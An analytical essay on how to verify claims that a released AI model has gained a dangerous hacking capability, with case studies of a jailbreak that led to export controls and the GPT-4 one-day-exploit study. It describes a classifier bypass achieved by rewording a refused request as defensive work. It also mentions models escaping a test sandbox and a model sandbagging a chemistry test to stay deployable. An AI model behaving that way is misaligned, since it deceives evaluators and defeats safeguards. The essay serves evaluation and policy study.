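# Verifying Claims That a Released AI Model Has a New Dangerous Capability

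## What a capability claim asserts and what can be wrong with it

A capability claim is a statement that a particular AI model can perform a particular task under stated conditions, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Companies that build the most advanced models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish results, usually in a document called a system card. Academics, security firms, government institutes and hobbyists continue testing after release, and occasionally one of them reports an ability that the developer did not. A post-release discovery is a capability that was first demonstrated or reported after the model became available to users. It matters whether such a report is true, because it may lead the developer to restrict or withdraw the model and, under some rules, may oblige the developer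 to notify an authority.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a system do what it should not, and an exploit is a working means of using that flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is hard. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI agents that attempt this, reports that attackers now have to chain several steps together and get past multiple built-in defences. A CVE entry is a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that assigns a number to each known flaw. The entry does not prove that a working exploit exists or that an AI model helped find the flaw.

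A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to keep people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or limiting who gets access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets a request past safeguards meant to stop it. An incident report describes, for a developer or an authority, something that has already happened, while a capability claim can be made without any incident. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

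### Why new capabilities turn up after release

A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that testing them all beforehand is nearly impossible. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem" and cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people" before it discovers some of what the model can do. For example, a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand attempts has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of a hundred runs, but will appear about a hundred times in a million attempts. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) adds that some risks exist only outside the laboratory, where the model interacts with other systems, other organisations and people who intend harm.

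Users also get better at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) sort the improvements that don't require a new model into three kinds: more computing power while the model works on a problem, better scaffolds and similar additions, and special assets such as classified data. Most of these cost much less than training a model, and others can freely copy a scaffold once its design is public.

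The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured how computing power affects model performance, counting that power in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which an outsider could easily afford. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance kept rising with computing power, with no plateau. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes, however, that on a medical benchmark every model levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computing power helps most where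 a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

GPT-5 shows how soon a new scaffold can change estimates of a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August 2025, rated the model about level with its predecessor o3 on hacking puzzles. Eight days later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported results from running GPT-5 inside XBOW's automated security-testing platform. The platform's pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% with a blend of two rival models to 79% with GPT-5, and it broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. XBOW, which sells the platform, compared models inside it, so its figures do not isolate how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. OpenAI had warned in the system card that its own results were probably lower bounds.

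A jailbreak may expose an ability the developer already knew about. Some developers test a version of the model without safeguards before release. If that test revealed the ability, an outsider who later reaches it with a jailbreak has found a hole in the safeguards, not a new capability. A similar mistake is possible when the outsider has trained the model further. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes an already reachable behaviour more likely from training that expands the range of behaviours the model can reach. After the second kind of training, the claim is about a modified model rather than the released one.

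### Six statements under one headline

Suppose a researcher reports that Q, a hypothetical model released three weeks earlier, wrote a working exploit for a flaw in a common file-server program. The headline is "Q can hack servers". A reader may take that to mean any of the following claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Q did it once | A full record of the run, the exact model version and settings, and a demonstration that the exploit works on an unaltered copy of the program |
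| Q does it at a stated rate | The number of attempts, failures included, and the number of different flaws |
| Q did not have the answer beforehand | Dates showing that no description of the flaw or exploit was in Q's training data or within its reach online |
| Q goes beyond other tools | Results on the same task from older models, ordinary security software and the same researcher without Q |
| Q makes a harmful actor more able | A comparison between people who have Q and similar people who do not |
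| Nobody knew this at release | The developer's system card and test records from before the release date |

Contamination means that a test's answers, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data or are somewhere the model can look them up. The baseline is what the same person could achieve with other available tools, including other models, and the capability gain is how far the model's output exceeds this baseline. Human uplift is the measured improvement in performance of people who have the model over similar people who do not.

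In one real case, the evidence supports some of these statements much better than others. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with no scaffold and no tools. Since nobody knew of the flaw, the model can hardly have memorised the answer. But this one finding doesn't show how often o3 succeeds. Heelan also ran o3 a hundred times on related code containing a flaw he already knew about. According to counts that the forum user drspod reproduced from his post, 8 runs found the flaw, 66 reported no bug and 28 gave false alarms (these add up to 102, so one of them is slightly off). Building an exploit for the new vulnerability would also have taken further work. And Heelan was already auditing that code and could tell a real bug from a false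 alarm, so his result is weak evidence about what a novice would get from the same model.

A claim can also be wrong about whether the capability is new. OpenAI had judged at o3's release, a month earlier, that the model fell short of its "High" threshold in cybersecurity. One good bug found by o3 does not contradict that judgment, because the threshold covers the whole field. Conversely, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models of that family as High in cybersecurity, so a later report that one of them broke into a server might only be an example of a capability already on record.

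Developers' test reports at release also vary. According to the comparison in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer reported hacking puzzles as pass@12 and self-improvement tests often as pass@1, while several others reported no tests. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A developer may therefore be right that a model failed a task at pass@1 even if an outsider saw it succeed on the fortieth try.

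### What a success shows and a failure does not

A commenter on Apollo Research's post *We need a science of evals* distinguished the finding "Here is a setup X where model M did Y" from the finding "there does not exist a setup X where model M does Y". One example is enough to establish the first, but no finite number of failures can establish the second, because another prompt, another scaffold or a larger budget might still succeed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore advise, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, treating any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound.

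Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use GPT-4 Turbo to show that a low test score may be far below a model's limit. The model at first exploited 5% of the cases on a benchmark of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Zero team, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who built the scaffold, also raised the top score on a harder set of memory flaws from 0.24 to 0.76. They still thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in practice, so even a perfect benchmark score should not be taken as proof of a practical capability.

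A repeat test can fail by chance alone. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At Heelan's rate of 8 in 100, ten attempts will all fail about 43% of the time, and a tester needs 36 attempts to bring the chance of total failure below 5%. A repeat with less computing power or a worse scaffold than the original will fail more often. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that a low score may reflect the test's set-up and not the model.

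When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) completed both that exercise and its companion. The later version's success does not prove that the earlier one could have completed the exercise, so a capability claim has to specify the exact version.

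A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. In the first part of its series, CSIS describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model read, during a test of its chemistry knowledge, that too high a score would rule out its deployment. The model reasoned that it should get only some of the answers right.

Failed attempts to reproduce a capability are still evidence. If the claimant states that Q succeeds nine times in ten, and ten careful attempts under the same conditions all fail, the stated rate is almost certainly wrong, even if the capability exists. A long run of failures by skilled testers also makes it less likely that a less skilled attacker would succeed. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what an evaluator must assume to infer safety from failures: that the tests cover every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the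 test task would also fail the real one, and that elicitation was adequate. They think evaluators might, with effort, justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no current way to do so for a model acting on its own.

The asymmetry holds only if the success is sound. A contaminated test, a faulty checker or a human hint during a run can make a model appear to have a capability it lacks. Even a sound success shows only that the model did that task in that setting.

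### When a skill becomes a dangerous capability

CSIS defines a skill as a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens" an obstacle on a plausible route to harm. It reserves "significantly dangerous" for a change that lets more people cause the harm, or lets people cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less chance of detection.

Ladders and gates can illustrate this. A gate is the point beyond which a specified harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The rungs of the ladder are the actor's expertise, money, materials, access and staff. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI can add others by writing code, supplying information or troubleshooting. But AI cannot add every rung. Someone who has no centrifuges is hardly nearer to a weapon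 after a model explains uranium enrichment to them.

So the danger in Q's exploit depends on who holds it. A criminal group that already has access to victims' networks and a way of collecting ransoms may have lacked only the exploit. A teenager with neither would still lack most of the steps an attack requires, while a state agency with its own exploit writers may only save time. An assessor would therefore ask which harm and which actor the claim concerns, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and what human work and physical obstacles remain. CSIS would also have the assessor ask whether the same skill helps defenders, as a tool that finds flaws can.

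The scheme does not quantify "materially", so two assessors could agree on every test result for Q and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Too early or too late

Someone has to decide what to do while most of this is still unknown. Reporting a false claim too early can set off disruptive action in which users lose a service and engineers drop other work, and people may then take the next warning less seriously. Such action can come quickly, as it did in June 2026 when Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 over a claim that was still untested. If the danger is real, a late report leaves the flaw unpatched and the safeguard unfixed while other people may discover or copy the method. CSIS sees a risk of both "overreaction and inaction" in debates about misaligned models, where people lack clear terms for what they have observed, and the same confusion can easily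 arise here.

Evidence for a capability claim arrives in stages. A claimant can show within hours that an exploit works. It takes longer to count successes over many runs or check what the model could have seen in training, and longer still to compare groups of people with and without the model. The first decision about a claim is therefore usually made when the only well-supported finding is that the model succeeded once.

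## The Claude Fable 5 case: action on a claim before it was tested

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models, a day after Amazon told officials about a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline that night. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

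Most of the public technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the result. The company had recently filed for a stock-market listing, and its last funding round valued it at $965 billion. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models could hinder the listing.

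Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, could find unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks, so in April Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations to repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A small number of these partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking.

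### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters cited a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

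Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to do security work that it had at first refused. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said instead that the warning began when the administration asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning,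 but does not say what they had found.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic said that nobody had begged or asked, and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat.

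The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a Commerce Department licence. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

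Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend. The first talks stalled, but on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than a hundred US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to US organisations first, while Anthropic continued negotiating access for its other partners.

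### What officials had to go on

Lutnick's letter of 12 June names a danger but gives no evidence for it. Reuters, which saw a copy, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in a statement the same day that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow potential jailbreak. However, the company had seen a report it believed was the basis of the order.

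Officials say they had more evidence than a phone call. A White House official told Politico that officials had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Another official, quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but this doesn't establish whether the tests came before or after the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models (S&P Global, 2026).

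So the government may have tested the claim, at least in part. But none of these officials named a task, a setting or a result. From what they said, an outsider can't tell whether the NSA repeated Amazon's test or only read about it.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the export limits. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how officials had learned of this, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust had already suffered when Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that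 officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

The scope of the order fits this second explanation. The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a hole in Fable 5's safeguards is little evidence about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards. If the real worry was who had access to Mythos 5, the relevant evidence was intelligence about that access, which no test of Amazon's prompts could have confirmed or refuted.

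### Whether the bypass worked

Amazon declined to discuss its findings publicly. Descriptions of its report come mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with flaws already in the CVE catalogue and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (another Anthropic model) to look for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. After the researchers reworded the request as ordinary defensive programming, Fable 5 did the work. Several manual steps then turned the output into scripts that check whether a fix works.

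Moussouris says this was not a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders routinely do and what they most need a model for. That is a fair description of the work, but the same work can help an attacker. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and one way to test the fix is to run code that triggers the flaw. Such code may be the start of an attack on a system that has not been fixed.

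Anthropic later conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's technique had got a borderline request past the classifiers. The company says it had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It calls this kind of jailbreak minor, and distinguishes it from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones.

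By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards let through something they were set to stop, so the bypass worked in at least that limited sense. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris gives the number of attempts, so their accounts don't show how often it worked.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests, so Moussouris was at least partly right that a fix would hurt defenders. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

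According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough, told the company so, and made it do more. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be strong by industry standards and still have a hole that officials want closed. The verdict that Anthropic attributes to CAISI is about the safeguards and doesn't establish whether Amazon had found a new capability.

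### Whether it exposed a new capability

To answer that, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and names three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case in the report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration:

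- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.7

If these results are right, the Amazon report contains no evidence of a capability gain, because a model already on the market could have produced the same exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8, which now receives the requests that Fable 5 blocks, is one of the models that found the same flaws.

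The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic ran it itself and does not report the prompts, the number of attempts or how much help each model had. Some of the flaws were in a public catalogue, so descriptions of them might have been in any of the models' training data.

A more serious limit is that the tasks were too easy to tell the models apart. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, can reproduce the exploit, so the test cannot show what Fable 5 can do that Haiku cannot. To find out whether the technique also gave access to Mythos-level hacking, a tester would have to try it on targets that defeat the weaker models. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but describes no test of that kind. Its results therefore show that Amazon had not demonstrated a new capability, but are weaker evidence that the technique could not have exposed one.

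Anthropic's first description of the evidence was also incomplete. On 12 June it mentioned "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not exploit code. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic described the one exploit demonstration in its post of 30 June. The omission does not affect the comparison, but anyone who relied on the 12 June statement would have missed the part of the report that worried Amazon most.

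Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 80 signatures by 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signers called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the reported findings.

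The letter is useful as testimony from people who work with these models every day. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so the letter is not a repeat of Amazon's test. The signers and Anthropic agree about the tasks in the report but disagree about how exceptional the underlying model is. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

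### Whether the order was proportionate

The government's case depends on that underlying model. An administration official told Axios that officials did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. If so, what people obtained by bypassing the safeguards this time matters less than what they might obtain next time. Anthropic had argued for months that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and outsiders found a gap in them within days. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

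Urgency was also an argument for acting before the claim was tested. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative move, in which officials stop the export first and judge the technical merits afterwards. The law firm finds the government's case persuasive. The argument is attractive because a needless suspension is easier to undo than a late one. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on in July, but nobody could have taken back an exploit that a foreign intelligence service might already have made with it.

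Officials were also unhappy with how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic at first maintained that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. If the officials' version is accurate, the order is easier to defend, because an authority has more reason to step in when a developer won't investigate, although the developer may still be right about the evidence.

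The urgency argument is weakest for the comparison with other models, because that comparison takes only hours. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models had the level of capability shown in the report. The government could have checked this by asking CAISI to run the same tasks on the same models overnight. Finding out whether the technique worked on harder targets would have taken longer, so the case for acting before testing is stronger there.

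Even then, the order was very broad, shutting out allies as well as adversaries and, in practice, Americans too. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The Amazon report, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, does not justify an order that broad. Secret evidence of foreign access might, but the government has not published any.

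Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models, since every safeguard in use is vulnerable to one. This is a good argument against a general rule, but a weaker one against a rule for Mythos-level models only, which the officials said they were applying.

Much of the other criticism concerned procedure. The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Kessler testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Others doubted that the power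 applied, because people use these models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidentiary threshold his department had applied, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated all of them by the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner accepts that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be warranted, but he told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards.

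Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Ma's *'It's not a jailbreak'* (2026) that AI companies might now be less willing to discuss potential vulnerabilities with the government, since Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Anthropic, however, has so far promised to share more, by notifying the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and giving it earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also opened a channel for outside reports and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

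## Headline success rates: the claim that GPT-4 exploited 87% of vulnerabilities

Nobody in the Fable 5 dispute published a figure for how often the bypass worked, but a published figure can mislead too. In a well-known example, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could exploit 87% of a set of real software flaws.

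A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the owner of a particular system has not yet patched. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the people running the software don't know about. The study tested GPT-4 on 15 published flaws, so the 87% success rate may not hold for published flaws in general. A tool that could turn 87% of all published flaws into working exploits would be a serious danger, because many organisations patch slowly.

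The 87% figure spread more widely than the conditions under which it was measured. In September 2024, Gregory told IBM's readers in *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* that language models were "very effective" at launching attacks. ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* covered the same study under the opposite headline. The results could support either headline, since GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities and the nine other models exploited none.

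### What the researchers tested

Fang and colleagues took their flaws from the CVE catalogue and from highly cited academic papers. They left out closed-source software, because vendors usually publish a flaw only after fixing it and a tester can't easily get the old version. They also left out open-source flaws they could not reproduce, for example because the CVE entry was too vague or the old software no longer installed properly. This left 14 flaws from the catalogue. The fifteenth, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 paper, and thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange.

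Most of the flaws were in web software. Five involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a page so that it runs in another visitor's browser. None involved memory corruption, the kind of flaw Heelan was looking for in the Linux kernel. Two were in a WordPress plugin and shared a CVE number, so the 15 tasks were not entirely separate. Eight were rated "high" or "critical" in severity.

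The agent was a simple 91-line program that connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a terminal, web search, a code interpreter and a tool for creating and editing files. GPT-4 took an average of 24 actions per run, reading the result of each before choosing the next. The researchers gave it a long prompt with instructions to be creative and not give up, and it could retrieve the CVE description of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. They ran it five times on each flaw, using isolated copies of the software, and judged manually whether an attack had worked.

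| Test of the GPT-4 agent | Result |
|---|---|
| With the CVE description, at least one success in five attempts | 13 of 15 flaws (86.7%) |
| With the CVE description, average over single attempts | 40.0% |
| The same five-attempt test, only flaws published after GPT-4's training cutoff | 9 of 11 flaws (82%) |
| Without the CVE description, at least one success in five attempts | 1 of 15 flaws (7%) |

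The model's training data stops at its training cutoff, here 6 November 2023. The agent failed on two flaws, both published after that date. In one case it could not navigate a website that relied heavily on JavaScript, and in the other the detailed description was in Chinese, which the researchers think may have confused it.

Without the descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one. Fang and colleagues add that it identified 55.6% of the flaws published after the cutoff. No whole number of successes out of 11 gives that percentage, but five out of nine does, so they may have left out two of the flaws.

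"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" estimates the cost at $3.52 per run. Dividing this by the 40% success rate gives $8.80 per exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert. The $25 figure assumes that the expert takes half an hour and is paid $50 an hour.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish their prompts, so the researchers offered the prompts only on request. They also did not release the agent's code or the records of its runs.

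### Rohlf's objections

Ten days after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He argues that GPT-4 found existing exploits on the web and combined them, rather than working out how to exploit anything itself. He considers this useful automation but not a new hacking ability.

Rohlf objects first to the choice of flaws. Thousands of CVEs appear every year, and these 15 were a tiny, mostly simple selection. He suspects this is because Fang and colleagues needed flaws they could reproduce, and complicated old systems are hard to rebuild. They give their selection rule but not how many flaws they considered and rejected, so a reader cannot tell how strongly the rule favoured easy ones.

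The severity ratings don't count against this objection, because they measure how much damage a flaw can do, not how hard it is to exploit. A flaw in the ticket-reservation system alf.io, for example, exposes a secret key and is rated 8.8 out of 10, but according to Rohlf, exploiting it takes a single web request. The agent took 35 actions on average on alf.io, so flaws that are easy for someone who has read the write-up were not always easy for the agent. Rohlf is right that the 87% applies only to fairly simple flaws in software that is easy to install, but attackers use simple flaws too.

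Rohlf's most damaging objection is that the agent could search the web for exploits. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long and all linked from the flaws' entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Counting only flaws published after the training cutoff makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the exploits, but the agent could still have found them during the test.

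Fang and colleagues do not report a run with the CVE description but without web search, which would have done much to settle this. They instead removed the description, and the success rate fell sharply. Both sides would expect that drop, because without the description the agent has no information about where in the software to look or which exploit to search for.

Rohlf tried the missing test on one flaw. He gave GPT-4 only the CVE description, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. This is also weak evidence, because it covers a single flaw and Rohlf does not mention giving GPT-4 a terminal, with which it might have found the detail by trial and error.

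Rohlf found exploits for 11 of the flaws. Even if the agent copied one for each, at least two of its 13 successes must have come about in some other way, unless Rohlf missed an exploit. So web search could account for most of the 87%, but probably not all of it.

Nobody can tell which successes were copies without the records of the runs, so Rohlf's complaint about openness matters. He thinks publication would have put nobody at risk, because we should presume attackers already have similar tools. The researchers had a reasonable case for withholding the prompt, given OpenAI's request, but they could have published the number of successes on each flaw and a list of the web pages the agent opened. Neither would have helped an attacker much, and the list would probably have settled the argument about copying.

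Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, in comments to Gregory, also wondered whether "autonomous" meant that no human intervened. Fang and colleagues do not describe giving any hints during a run, but people chose the target, wrote the prompt and decided whether the attack had succeeded.

Fang and colleagues do not seem to have answered Rohlf directly. Their next study comes closest to a reply, because they kept its agents from searching for the flaws.

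### How much 15 tasks can show

Suppose that the 15 flaws had been a random sample of all one-day vulnerabilities. Thirteen successes would still leave the true rate uncertain. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest method gives 69% to 104% here, which is absurd. The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples and with rates close to 0% or 100%:

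(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 13 successes in 15 tasks, the interval is about 62% to 96%. For the 9 successes in 11 tasks on later flaws, it is 52% to 95%.

The same formula gives a range of 1% to 30% for the agent without descriptions, which succeeded once. That is far below the range for the agent with descriptions, so the large effect of the description is the study's firmest result. The scores of zero are less certain than they look, because a model that fails on all 15 flaws could still have a true success rate of up to 20%.

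These intervals account for chance in sampling the tasks, but not for bias in choosing them. If the researchers picked easy vulnerabilities, the interval is for the success rate on easy vulnerabilities, and a larger sample chosen the same way would only estimate that rate more precisely.

A success rate will also overstate how well an agent does on new flaws if researchers adjust the prompt until it works on the same 15 flaws they use to measure that rate. Fang and colleagues do not mention whether they settled on their prompt before trying it on these tasks.

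### Five attempts instead of one

The 87% is a pass@5 figure, so one success in five attempts was enough. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent has a 40% chance of success per attempt, all five attempts fail with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%, so pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) is about 92%. Ten attempts would raise the figure above 99%, even though the agent would be no better at the task.

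The observed 87% is close to 92%, but the formula assumes that all flaws are equally hard. An average of 40% could mean that the agent exploits each flaw two times in five, or that it always exploits six of the flaws and never the other nine, in which case pass@5 would also be 40%. A reader needs the success rate on each flaw to tell these cases apart.

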